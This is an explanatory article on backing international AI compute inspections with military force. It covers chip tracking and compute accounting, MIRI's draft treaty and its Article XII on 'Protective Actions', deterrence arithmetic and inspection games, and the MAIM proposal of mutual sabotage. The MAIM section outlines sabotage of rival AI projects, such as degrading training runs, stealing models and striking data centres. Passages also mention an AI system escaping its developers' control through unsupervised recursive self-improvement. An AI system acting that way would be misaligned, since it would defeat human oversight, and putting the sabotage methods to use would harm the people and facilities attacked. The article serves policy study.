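# Backing AI compute inspections with military force: deterrence and the risk of escalation

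## What compute inspections are and what armed backing would add

A compute inspection is a check by foreign or international inspectors on where a country keeps its AI chips and what it uses them for. "Compute" means the processing power of the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. No international system of such inspections exists, but researchers have drafted several, usually as part of a treaty to stop or slow the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all intellectual tasks. Under such a treaty, rival governments would have to give up something they want and trust each other to do the same, so the drafts include inspections to check that they do.

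Some drafts also let states attack a facility that breaks the rules. Here, *armed backing* means announcing that one is ready to use military force, including sabotage, if a government refuses inspectors or the inspectors find a violation. Supporters expect this to deter cheating, but critics think rivals will see it as preparation for war.

### Why the proposals centre on chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips running together for weeks or months. The chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike algorithms and data sets, which anyone can copy onto a drive. The chips also need buildings with a large power supply. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of eight proposed agreements, a site that draws 10 megawatts can run about 10,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.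 This works out to about a kilowatt per chip, including its share of the building's equipment.

Very few firms can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre, and that in the worst case the parties could halt production.

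Chips already in use are harder to account for. The same survey cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, which leaves about 4.5 million, more than a fifth, without a named owner.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give several reasons besides the narrow supply chain for tracking chips rather than buildings. A secret data centre may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model, so the largest building is no longer a reliable sign of the largest project.

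This approach assumes that reaching a dangerous AI capability takes many chips, which may not remain true. If developers learn to do it with fewer, more actors can break an agreement and inspectors have to watch smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, and say further research is needed on whether such chips could be used for a violation.

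### What inspectors would check

Seven of the eight proposals in that survey include on-site inspectors, and most of the eight include challenge inspections, which are on-demand visits to sites the inspectors choose. The inspectors would check where the chips are, how large the clusters are and how their owners use them.

Location is the simplest thing to verify. A government declares its chips, and inspectors visit the data centres, count what they find and install cameras to make sure nothing leaves. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, given access. A more technical method would check a chip's location remotely. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time the reply, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, so a government that extracted the key could fake the location.

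Most draft rules apply only above some threshold, commonly the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which is a rough proxy for how dangerous the finished model might be. Inspectors would like to ignore sites too small to reach the threshold, but this is risky because several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together through distributed training. One remedy is to restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, enough to answer users' text queries but too slow to contribute efficiently to a larger training run.

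How the chips are used is the hardest thing to establish. Under what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors try to confirm enough of it that the unexplained chip-hours would be too few for a violation. A hypothetical site with 10,000 chips would have 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. If inspectors confirmed 7 million of them, they would still have to judge whether the other 200,000 were enough for a forbidden run. They could confirm an entry by rerunning part of the declared work, but this requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Most of the mechanisms in their report need years of research first, but physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

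Koopmanschap and Barten describe a fallback for hardware that nobody can verify. Operators switch it off, inspectors confirm that it stays off, and the whole facility shuts down as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient for chips covered by the inspection regime, but it depends on the host government allowing the shutdown. Neither work addresses what should happen if the host refuses. Scher and Thiergart set enforcement aside, and Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, leaving penalties to whatever institution the treaty creates. Armed backing is one proposal for enforcing compliance when a host refuses.

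### Where things stand at the end of 2026

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead the coalition. Their actual talks are far more modest. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch a new one, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

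The September summit in Washington gave that dialogue its form. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese text has the same two items but uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American title does not refer to superintelligence in the sense above. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

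Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the US-China dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post quoted by Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That position would presumably rule out an international inspectorate. Outside government, a vice president of OpenAI said in May that the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a more modest exchange of technical practice, with no arms-control-style bargain.

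Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share best practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the alert channel, according to Mint. Afterwards he told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Press reports of the meeting mention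 no inspections of chips or data centres. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Existing controls on chips are national. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that two Chinese ministries objected. These export rules limit what a rival can buy or rent, but they don't reveal how it uses the chips it already has.

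Recommendations published in September by American and Chinese experts do not include an inspection body either, at least as described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote them, and both take part in an expert dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also asked for protections for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

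The hotline matters for armed backing because it would let one government say that an operation was accidental before the other retaliated. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that such lines work. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the February 2023 balloon incident, and she expects that in a crisis nobody in the Chinese system would talk until the leadership had decided on a response, which could take days. Neither government has publicly endorsed the recommendations.

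### From protest to air strike

Suppose an inspection regime existed, and inspectors returned to a data hall to find a third of the racks gone. The host might be engaged in *evasion*, secretly breaking an agreement it claims to keep. It might have begun a *breakout*, a rapid move, open or secret, from compliance to the forbidden capability. Or it might have sent the racks for repair and made a mistake in the paperwork.

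The mildest response is a protest, in which the other parties publish the finding and demand an explanation. This is easy to do and allows for the possibility that the explanation is innocent. Sanctions are stronger, and could have some effect because a handful of countries could cut off new chips, memory and manufacturing equipment. But they do little about the chips already in the data center, and a government close to finishing its model may not care about next year's deliveries.

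Cyber sabotage could corrupt a training run on the existing chips or damage the machines through their cooling or power supply, and the attacker might be able to deny it. Seizure means taking the chips, either by stopping a ship that carries them or by sending troops to the site. An air strike destroys the building and quite possibly kills the people in it, and is the hardest of the three to deny.

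Sabotage, seizure and air strikes count as armed backing if a state has announced beforehand that it is ready to use them against another country. The announcement is part of the definition because a secret plan cannot deter anyone. Protest and sanctions do not count, nor does confiscation of chips by police from a company in their own country, which is domestic law enforcement. Cyber sabotage is treated as force here because it damages another state's facility without that state's consent, though some governments might want to place it below that threshold. Sisson's recommendation would not rule out cyber sabotage, since a human being could still give the order.

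### What a threat does to the state that receives it

Strategists have a vocabulary for such threats, and one imaginary data centre with 50,000 declared chips is enough to illustrate it.

*Deterrence* prevents an act by making a state expect to lose more than it would gain. For example, the government keeps the 50,000 chips on permitted work because it expects to lose the whole site if inspectors catch it training a forbidden model. *Compellence* uses a threat to make a state do something, as when a rival announces that it will bomb the site unless the government admits inspectors by the end of the month. Armed backing usually involves both, because it is meant to deter violations and to compel a government that refuses inspectors to admit them. Yielding to compellence is more visible, since the government has to open its gates in public, whereas a deterred government can do nothing and deny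 that it ever meant to cheat.

*Credibility* is the degree to which the target believes that the other side will carry out a threat or a promise. A nuclear-armed government, for example, may doubt that anyone would risk nuclear war over a training run in one of its data centres. *Assurance* is a promise, believed by the target, that it will not be attacked if it complies. For example, a government lets inspectors map its data centre halls because it trusts that the map will not be used to plan an airstrike.

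A state launches a *pre-emptive attack* to stop an attack it believes is imminent. For example, it might bomb a data centre because it thinks the AI systems inside will disable its power grid within hours. A state launches a *preventive attack* to stop a danger it expects later. It might bomb the same data centre because the model in training there might give its rival a decisive advantage in two years. Strikes to enforce a limit on training would nearly always be preventive, since the danger lies in what the finished model could do.

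A *security dilemma* arises when one state's measures for its own safety make another feel less safe. For example, a state might move bombers within range of a neighbour's data centre to protect the inspection regime, and the neighbour might respond by putting its next 50,000 chips underground, even though the data centre has passed every inspection.

A little arithmetic connects these ideas. Let $p_v$ be the chance of attack that a government expects if it violates the agreement, and $p_c$ the chance it expects if it complies. Let $L$ be its loss from an attack, and $G$ its expected gain from the violation, allowing for the chance that an attack cuts the project short. The threat deters only if

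$$(p_v - p_c) \times L > G.$$

Suppose $L$ is 100 and $G$ is 30. A government that expects attack with probability 0.5 if it cheats and 0.05 if it complies faces an extra expected loss of 45 from cheating. This is more than $G$, so it complies. If the probability of attack despite compliance rises to 0.25 in its estimate, the extra loss falls to 25, which is less than $G$. Cheating is then the better choice, although the threat against cheats is as credible as before.

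Credibility raises the probability that a government will be attacked if it cheats, and assurance lowers the probability that it will be attacked even if it complies. The same bombers, target lists and public warnings may raise both probabilities. A government planning to cheat may see them and give up the idea, while one that has kept every rule may conclude that complying won't keep it safe. It is an open question whether armed backing would frighten cheats more than it would alarm states that comply.

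## The case for backing inspections with force

Supporters of backing inspections with force think it would frighten cheats far more than it would alarm governments that comply, and that the danger from AI justifies the remaining risk. They expect a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, including its builders. If they are right, a secret training run in one country threatens every other country, and finding and reporting the run is not enough.

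### Yudkowsky's article of 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought this position to a wide audience in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023. An open letter released the same day asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down large clusters of chips and track every chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

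Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

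Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, and Yudkowsky published a clarification two days later. He meant a conventional attack on the data centre, even if its owner is a nuclear power that threatens to retaliate. The nuclear risk would come from the retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

The clarification also explains why Yudkowsky wanted the threat made in public. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believe that a large cluster could destroy humanity, and Russia starts to build one. Russia promises nuclear retaliation against any attack and expects the allies to back down, but they intend to strike anyway. The result is a war that an early and explicit warning might have prevented. This reasoning holds even if the allies are wrong about the cluster, because Russia has to predict what they will do based on what they believe.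 Yudkowsky adds that a similar lack of clarity started both world wars, though he gives that claim only one sentence.

He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance threatening to bomb a non-member would be extraordinary. But he thought a plan that needed every country to volunteer could never work, while a coalition of nuclear powers might succeed even without Russia. He did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal. He thought people who call for an effective treaty should admit the harm that enforcing it may cause, including war or sanctions that starve families.

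### What the drafts would forbid

MIRI's Technical Governance Team later turned the idea into legal text, publishing an example agreement in November 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). A very similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's drafters write that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that their numbers are best guesses.

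Under both texts, any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The annotated treaty would give governments 120 days to find these clusters and move them to declared sites. That would be hard if more than a fifth of the world's frontier chips still had no named owner, as in Epoch AI's count. Governments would then have to update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. If racks were missing from a data hall and the host said they had gone for repair, it would have to show that it had announced the move.

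Training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations would be illegal, as would further training of an existing model using more than $10^{23}$ operations. Developers would need approval before starting a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are low by current standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, four times the legal maximum.

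The drafters tolerate clusters of 16 chips because one would take years to perform $10^{24}$ operations. Sixteen H100s can perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second, so they would need two years at full speed. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so four years is more realistic. Many small clusters working together could reach that total sooner. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit on the memory in each cluster to make this harder, as it explained in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

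The drafts also restrict research, because better algorithms would make the training limits useless over time. MIRI's team relies on an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years, a legal run of $10^{24}$ operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes $27 \times 10^{24}$ today. The restrictions would cover research on better methods of training frontier models, distributed training, forms of AI other than machine learning, and faster AI chips. An international office would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors in organisations they considered risky.

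### Article XII, clause by clause

*Article XII* of the annotated treaty authorises "Protective Actions", its term for sabotage, seizure and military attack. A party may act when it has "credible evidence" that a state or any other actor is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits, or imminently intends to. This applies even if the target has not signed the treaty. The attacker does not have to prove the target's aim, because under the treaty's definitions any unauthorised development above the training limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence.

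The treaty's Executive Council can recommend Protective Actions after it finds a violation, but Article XII does not require a party to wait for that recommendation before attacking. The article bases these actions on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, a reading that many lawyers would contest. It calls them "pre-emptive", though most would be preventive.

Force is supposed to be a last resort, used only after the attacker has tried other measures such as trade or financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations" could easily become the normal case. Secret training runs last weeks or months, while sanctions can take years to have an effect, so almost any late discovery would be time-sensitive.

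The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters, and military attacks that disable or destroy AI hardware. A party may also disable specific facilities that directly enable AI development, which might include a chip factory or a power station that supplies only one data centre. The attacker must keep harm to civilians and essential services low where practical, "subject to mission requirements". It may not use the action as a pretext to take territory, change a regime or extract resources.

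When the attack starts, or as soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement that explains the attack's purpose, identifies the activities and assets it targets, and gives the conditions on which it will end. The attacker must also commit to stopping once the target meets those conditions. This is the closest the article comes to assurance, since the targeted government learns that the war has limits and how to end it. But the government receives the statement only when the attack begins or later.

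The military action can end when the treaty's agency, the ISIA, certifies that the forbidden work has stopped or verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed its chips. It can also end when the attacker decides that the threat has abated. Another paragraph says that action will end once "AIAI" verifies that the threat is gone, but the draft never defines an AIAI. The name is presumably left over from an earlier version, though a real treaty would need to avoid such an error in the clause on when the bombing stops.

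The other parties promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. This promise does least to restrain the country that is attacked, which is where the risk of war is greatest. A country outside the treaty has not made the promise, and a member can say that the attack was not measured. The promise may do more to restrain other countries. If the target's allies have signed, they have agreed in advance to stay out of the fight, and the target knows this when it decides whether to cheat.

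The Executive Council would review every action afterwards. If it found that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it could demand more monitoring of the attacker, call for sanctions, or even recommend Protective Actions against it. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide such questions by majority, so none of the five would have a veto.

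A government that withdraws from the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Even after leaving, it could still be attacked if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

### How MIRI's own agreement differs

*An International Agreement*, from MIRI's governance team, contains almost the same Article XII as the annotated treaty, but a different institution would apply it. The Executive Council would begin with the United States and China as its only members. Challenge inspections would need consensus rather than the majority the annotated treaty requires, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, each country would run its own verification effort and receive everything the inspectors collected.

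The body of the paper also describes enforcement more mildly than the article does. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, after which countries could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI [artificial superintelligence] development". The drafters are much franker in the notes to the article, where they acknowledge that comparable agreements often leave such threats implicit. They made theirs explicit because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences. Writing the threat down also let them put limits on it. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

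David Abecassis, one of the drafters, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it with past cases in which former enemies united against an urgent common threat. The comparison helps explain why members would promise not to retaliate for one another's strikes. It fits less well because a defensive alliance normally faces an outside enemy, while the two countries most able to build a superintelligence would lead this coalition.

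### Why inspection might not be enough

The argument for force depends on how little it would take for an agreement to fail. *An International Agreement* estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Several countries have built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the world has so far survived. By contrast, the annotated treaty treats a single superintelligence anywhere as comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so it cannot allow even one exception.

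Much then depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Yudkowsky thinks it close to certain. For readers who are less sure, the MIRI paper argues that a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of the researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. But these figures are for advanced AI as a whole, and a government has to decide whether to strike one building. Suppose an air strike on it carries a 5% chance of nuclear war. The strike would be easy to defend if the training run inside had a 50% chance of killing everyone. If that chance were only 1%, the strike could easily be more dangerous than the training run, even for someone who puts the total risk from AI at 10%.

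The second part of the argument is that sanctions may work too slowly, since they do little about the chips a violator already has. MIRI's drafters admit that this is a weakness of their plan. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave plenty of time for sanctions to work. The drafters chose to leave the chips running so that people could go on using existing AI. To address the added risk, they rely on verification and the political will to enforce the agreement. The threat of force is therefore needed partly because the chips are kept, and a coalition that disliked the threat could rely on it less by keeping fewer chips.

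Inspection also does little against open defiance. Inspectors can expose a secret project, but they have no way to stop a government that expels them and continues. Other countries would then know about the project, but could only watch, apply pressure or attack.

The drafters think the threat of bombing is needed because some governments will not believe that superintelligence would kill their own people. A leader who expects superintelligence to be fatal has no reason to build it, so the threat is meant for leaders who think it would make them rich or powerful.

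### When cheating would pay

An illustrative calculation shows how inspections and force are supposed to work together. Its numbers are invented and do not come from MIRI or any other source.

Suppose that complying is worth $V$ to a government, and that the finished forbidden model would be worth $G$. Let $d$ be the chance that someone detects the project in time to act, $f$ the chance that force follows detection, and $s$ the chance that force stops the project. An attack also costs the government $L$ in lives and property, whether or not it succeeds. Evading the agreement is then worth

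$$(1 - dfs)G - dfL.$$

Let $G$ be 100, $L$ 60, $V$ 20 and $s$ 0.8. The government will evade whenever evasion is worth more than 20.

| Chance of detection in time ($d$) | Chance that force follows ($f$) | Value of evading | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 58 | Evade |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 37 | Evade |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 24.4 | Evade |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −13.4 | Comply |

Improving only the inspections, or only the threat, does not change the government's choice here. With these numbers it complies only if $d$ multiplied by $f$ is greater than

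$$\frac{G - V}{sG + L} = \frac{80}{140} \approx 0.57.$$

If the government thinks the chance of an attack is only 0.5, even perfect inspectors will not deter it. Supporters of armed backing have this in mind when they say that inspection alone is too weak. Deterrence would also fail if inspectors caught only half of all violations in time, even if an attack were certain to follow each one they caught.

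The formula counts force as the only penalty, which favours the supporters' conclusion. If detection brought sanctions and $d$ were 0.9, the government would comply without any threat of force as long as the sanctions cost it more than 89. That is nearly as much as the forbidden model is worth to it, but a country that depends on imported chips and foreign trade might lose that much.

Other simplifications matter too. The value of complying is fixed at 20, but a government that feared attack even if it complied would value compliance less. A strike is assumed to either succeed completely or fail, whereas a real one might only delay the project. The attacker's own risks enter only through $f$, which a nuclear-armed government would probably estimate as low. $G$ also depends on what the government believes. If it shares Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence, $G$ is hugely negative and no threat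 is necessary.

### Inspection games

The calculation treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors choose how often to look, and governments respond to that choice. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s using inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break a rule. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Melvin Dresher (1962) gave the inspector fewer visits than there were chances to cheat, so the inspector had to keep the timing of visits unpredictable. MIRI's inspectors would face a similar problem, because both drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year unless the Executive Council changes the limit.

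In the simplest version of the game, neither side can stick to one choice. If the government always complied, the inspectors could save money by not inspecting, and the government would then gain by cheating. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

Suppose an inspection lowers the coalition's payoff by 5 and catching a violation raises it by 50. If the government cheats 10% of the time, the coalition does equally well whether or not it inspects. Suppose also that an inspection always reveals a violation in time, that force follows with probability 0.9, and that the other numbers are as before. If the coalition then inspects about 63% of the time, the government does equally well whether or not it cheats.

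If the damage from an attack doubles from 60 to 120, the government still cheats on 10% of occasions, because that rate depends only on the coalition's costs and benefits. The inspection rate, however, falls to 44%, so a coalition with more bombers might send fewer inspectors. George Tsebelis made the general point in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) that when enforcers respond strategically, a heavier penalty may change how much they enforce and leave the number of offences the same.

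The result changes if the coalition can commit in advance. Michael Maschler (1966), in *A Price Leadership Method for Solving the Inspector's Non-Constant-Sum Game*, let the inspector announce a strategy and then stick to it. If the coalition in the example binds itself to inspect on 64% of occasions, the government does better by always complying. Cheating falls from 10% to zero with almost the same number of inspections.

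This supports the view of Yudkowsky and the MIRI drafters that the coalition must announce its response beforehand. But to make that commitment, the coalition would have to keep paying for inspections that found nothing, perhaps for decades. It would also have to convince every government that it would still use force after a violation, when backing down might be the only way to avoid a war.

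## The case for mutual threats of sabotage, with inspections as a safeguard

MIRI's drafters want governments to agree on limits first and then back them with force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start with the threat of force, which they expect to exist whether or not anyone signs a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

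They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to sabotage its project before it is finished. If every leading state knows this, none has much reason to try. The three deny advocating attacks and compare themselves to analysts who described MAD without wanting a nuclear war. But they also recommend ways to preserve the standoff, which makes MAIM a policy proposal as well as a prediction.

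### Why a rival would attack

Suppose the United States sets out to build a superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, China is in danger along with everyone else. If it keeps control, it may be able to find China's nuclear submarines or build a missile defence that China cannot penetrate. Either outcome puts China's survival at risk, so China has a reason to stop the project early. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

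Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a country that started six months before its rival would make five years of progress before the rival began.

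Proponents cite as a precedent American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. The United States never attacked, although China had no nuclear weapons until 1964. The case shows that governments consider preventive attacks but may decide against them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. They also reject a national crash programme to build superintelligence first, because it would need a huge complex that satellites could easily see, and rivals would not wait for it to succeed.

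### The steps from espionage to strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions on an escalation ladder, from least to most severe.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, secretly degrading its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
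| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to assets unrelated to AI |

They expect cyberattacks to make physical attacks unnecessary in most cases. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so sabotage can pass for an accident. Defence is slow and expensive. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also reach it during construction.

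Several measures are meant to keep the threats from leading to war. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of an invasion. They would put large data centres far from cities and keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. They would also agree not to fortify their AI projects, following the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

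This vulnerability may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that better AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### How inspections fit in

Inspectors under MIRI's treaty look for violations, while under MAIM they would help a government avoid attacking the wrong building. A country whose data centre only runs a consumer chatbot would admit inspectors so that its rival does not mistake the site for a superintelligence project.

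Hendrycks and colleagues also think the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections, which is compellence. They compare the arrangement to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other members' territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. They suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, examining code and commands on site. To protect secrets, they would report only whether the facility was creating a destabilising model.

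MAIM has no fixed limit on training runs like MIRI's $10^{24}$ operations, so a much larger run could be acceptable if rivals did not think it threatened them. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that growing wealth and better relations will let countries develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreement to share the benefits.

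### Would anyone see the red line?

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests mutual threats of sabotage against seven conditions for deterrence. The other government must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing a red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The deterring state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must exceed the gain from the forbidden action, and the other government must respond to incentives.

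Abecassis thinks MAIM's main weakness is the red line. Hendrycks proposes drawing it at fully automated recursion, but by then a rival may have very little time to react. AI systems also take over research gradually, so a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that the early stages of this shift are arguably visible already, because coding agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies.

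The demand for inspections is also circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but is supposed to obtain them by threatening to attack if the rival crosses it. MIRI's essay concludes that the state would have to threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis prefers an earlier line that is easier to see, drawn at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

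In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how spies could misjudge a rival's AI progress. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a superintelligence project. They might also miss a better algorithm, because it needs no new buildings. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. If both governments know that such mistakes are likely, each may decide to attack before the other does. Espionage could make matters worse, since information that reveals a rival's progress may also help the spy's own country catch up.

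*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that a recursion is a usable red line because in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. The paper adds that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Governments could clarify their limits through regular talks, and if those failed, a minor act of sabotage would show that a project had gone too far.

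The power grid is a favourable example because everyone would notice if it went down, but a recursion could begin inside a data centre without any change visible from outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Rivals would indeed misread each other without MAIM, but a misreading is more dangerous when both sides have attacks ready. The case for MAIM therefore depends on its talks and inspections preventing more mistakes than its threats make worse.

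### Would sabotage be enough?

Developers watch their training runs closely, and after an attack they can return to an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but he had not seen sabotage stop development.

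A government that hopes to dominate the world may accept a delay to its AI project. To deter it, a rival might have to threaten punishment well beyond that project, which makes a wider war more likely.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with the conditions that made MAD effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons survive to retaliate. None of these conditions is assured for attacks involving AI. They also doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate. They argue that China is close behind the United States and could probably steal an American model if it wanted to.

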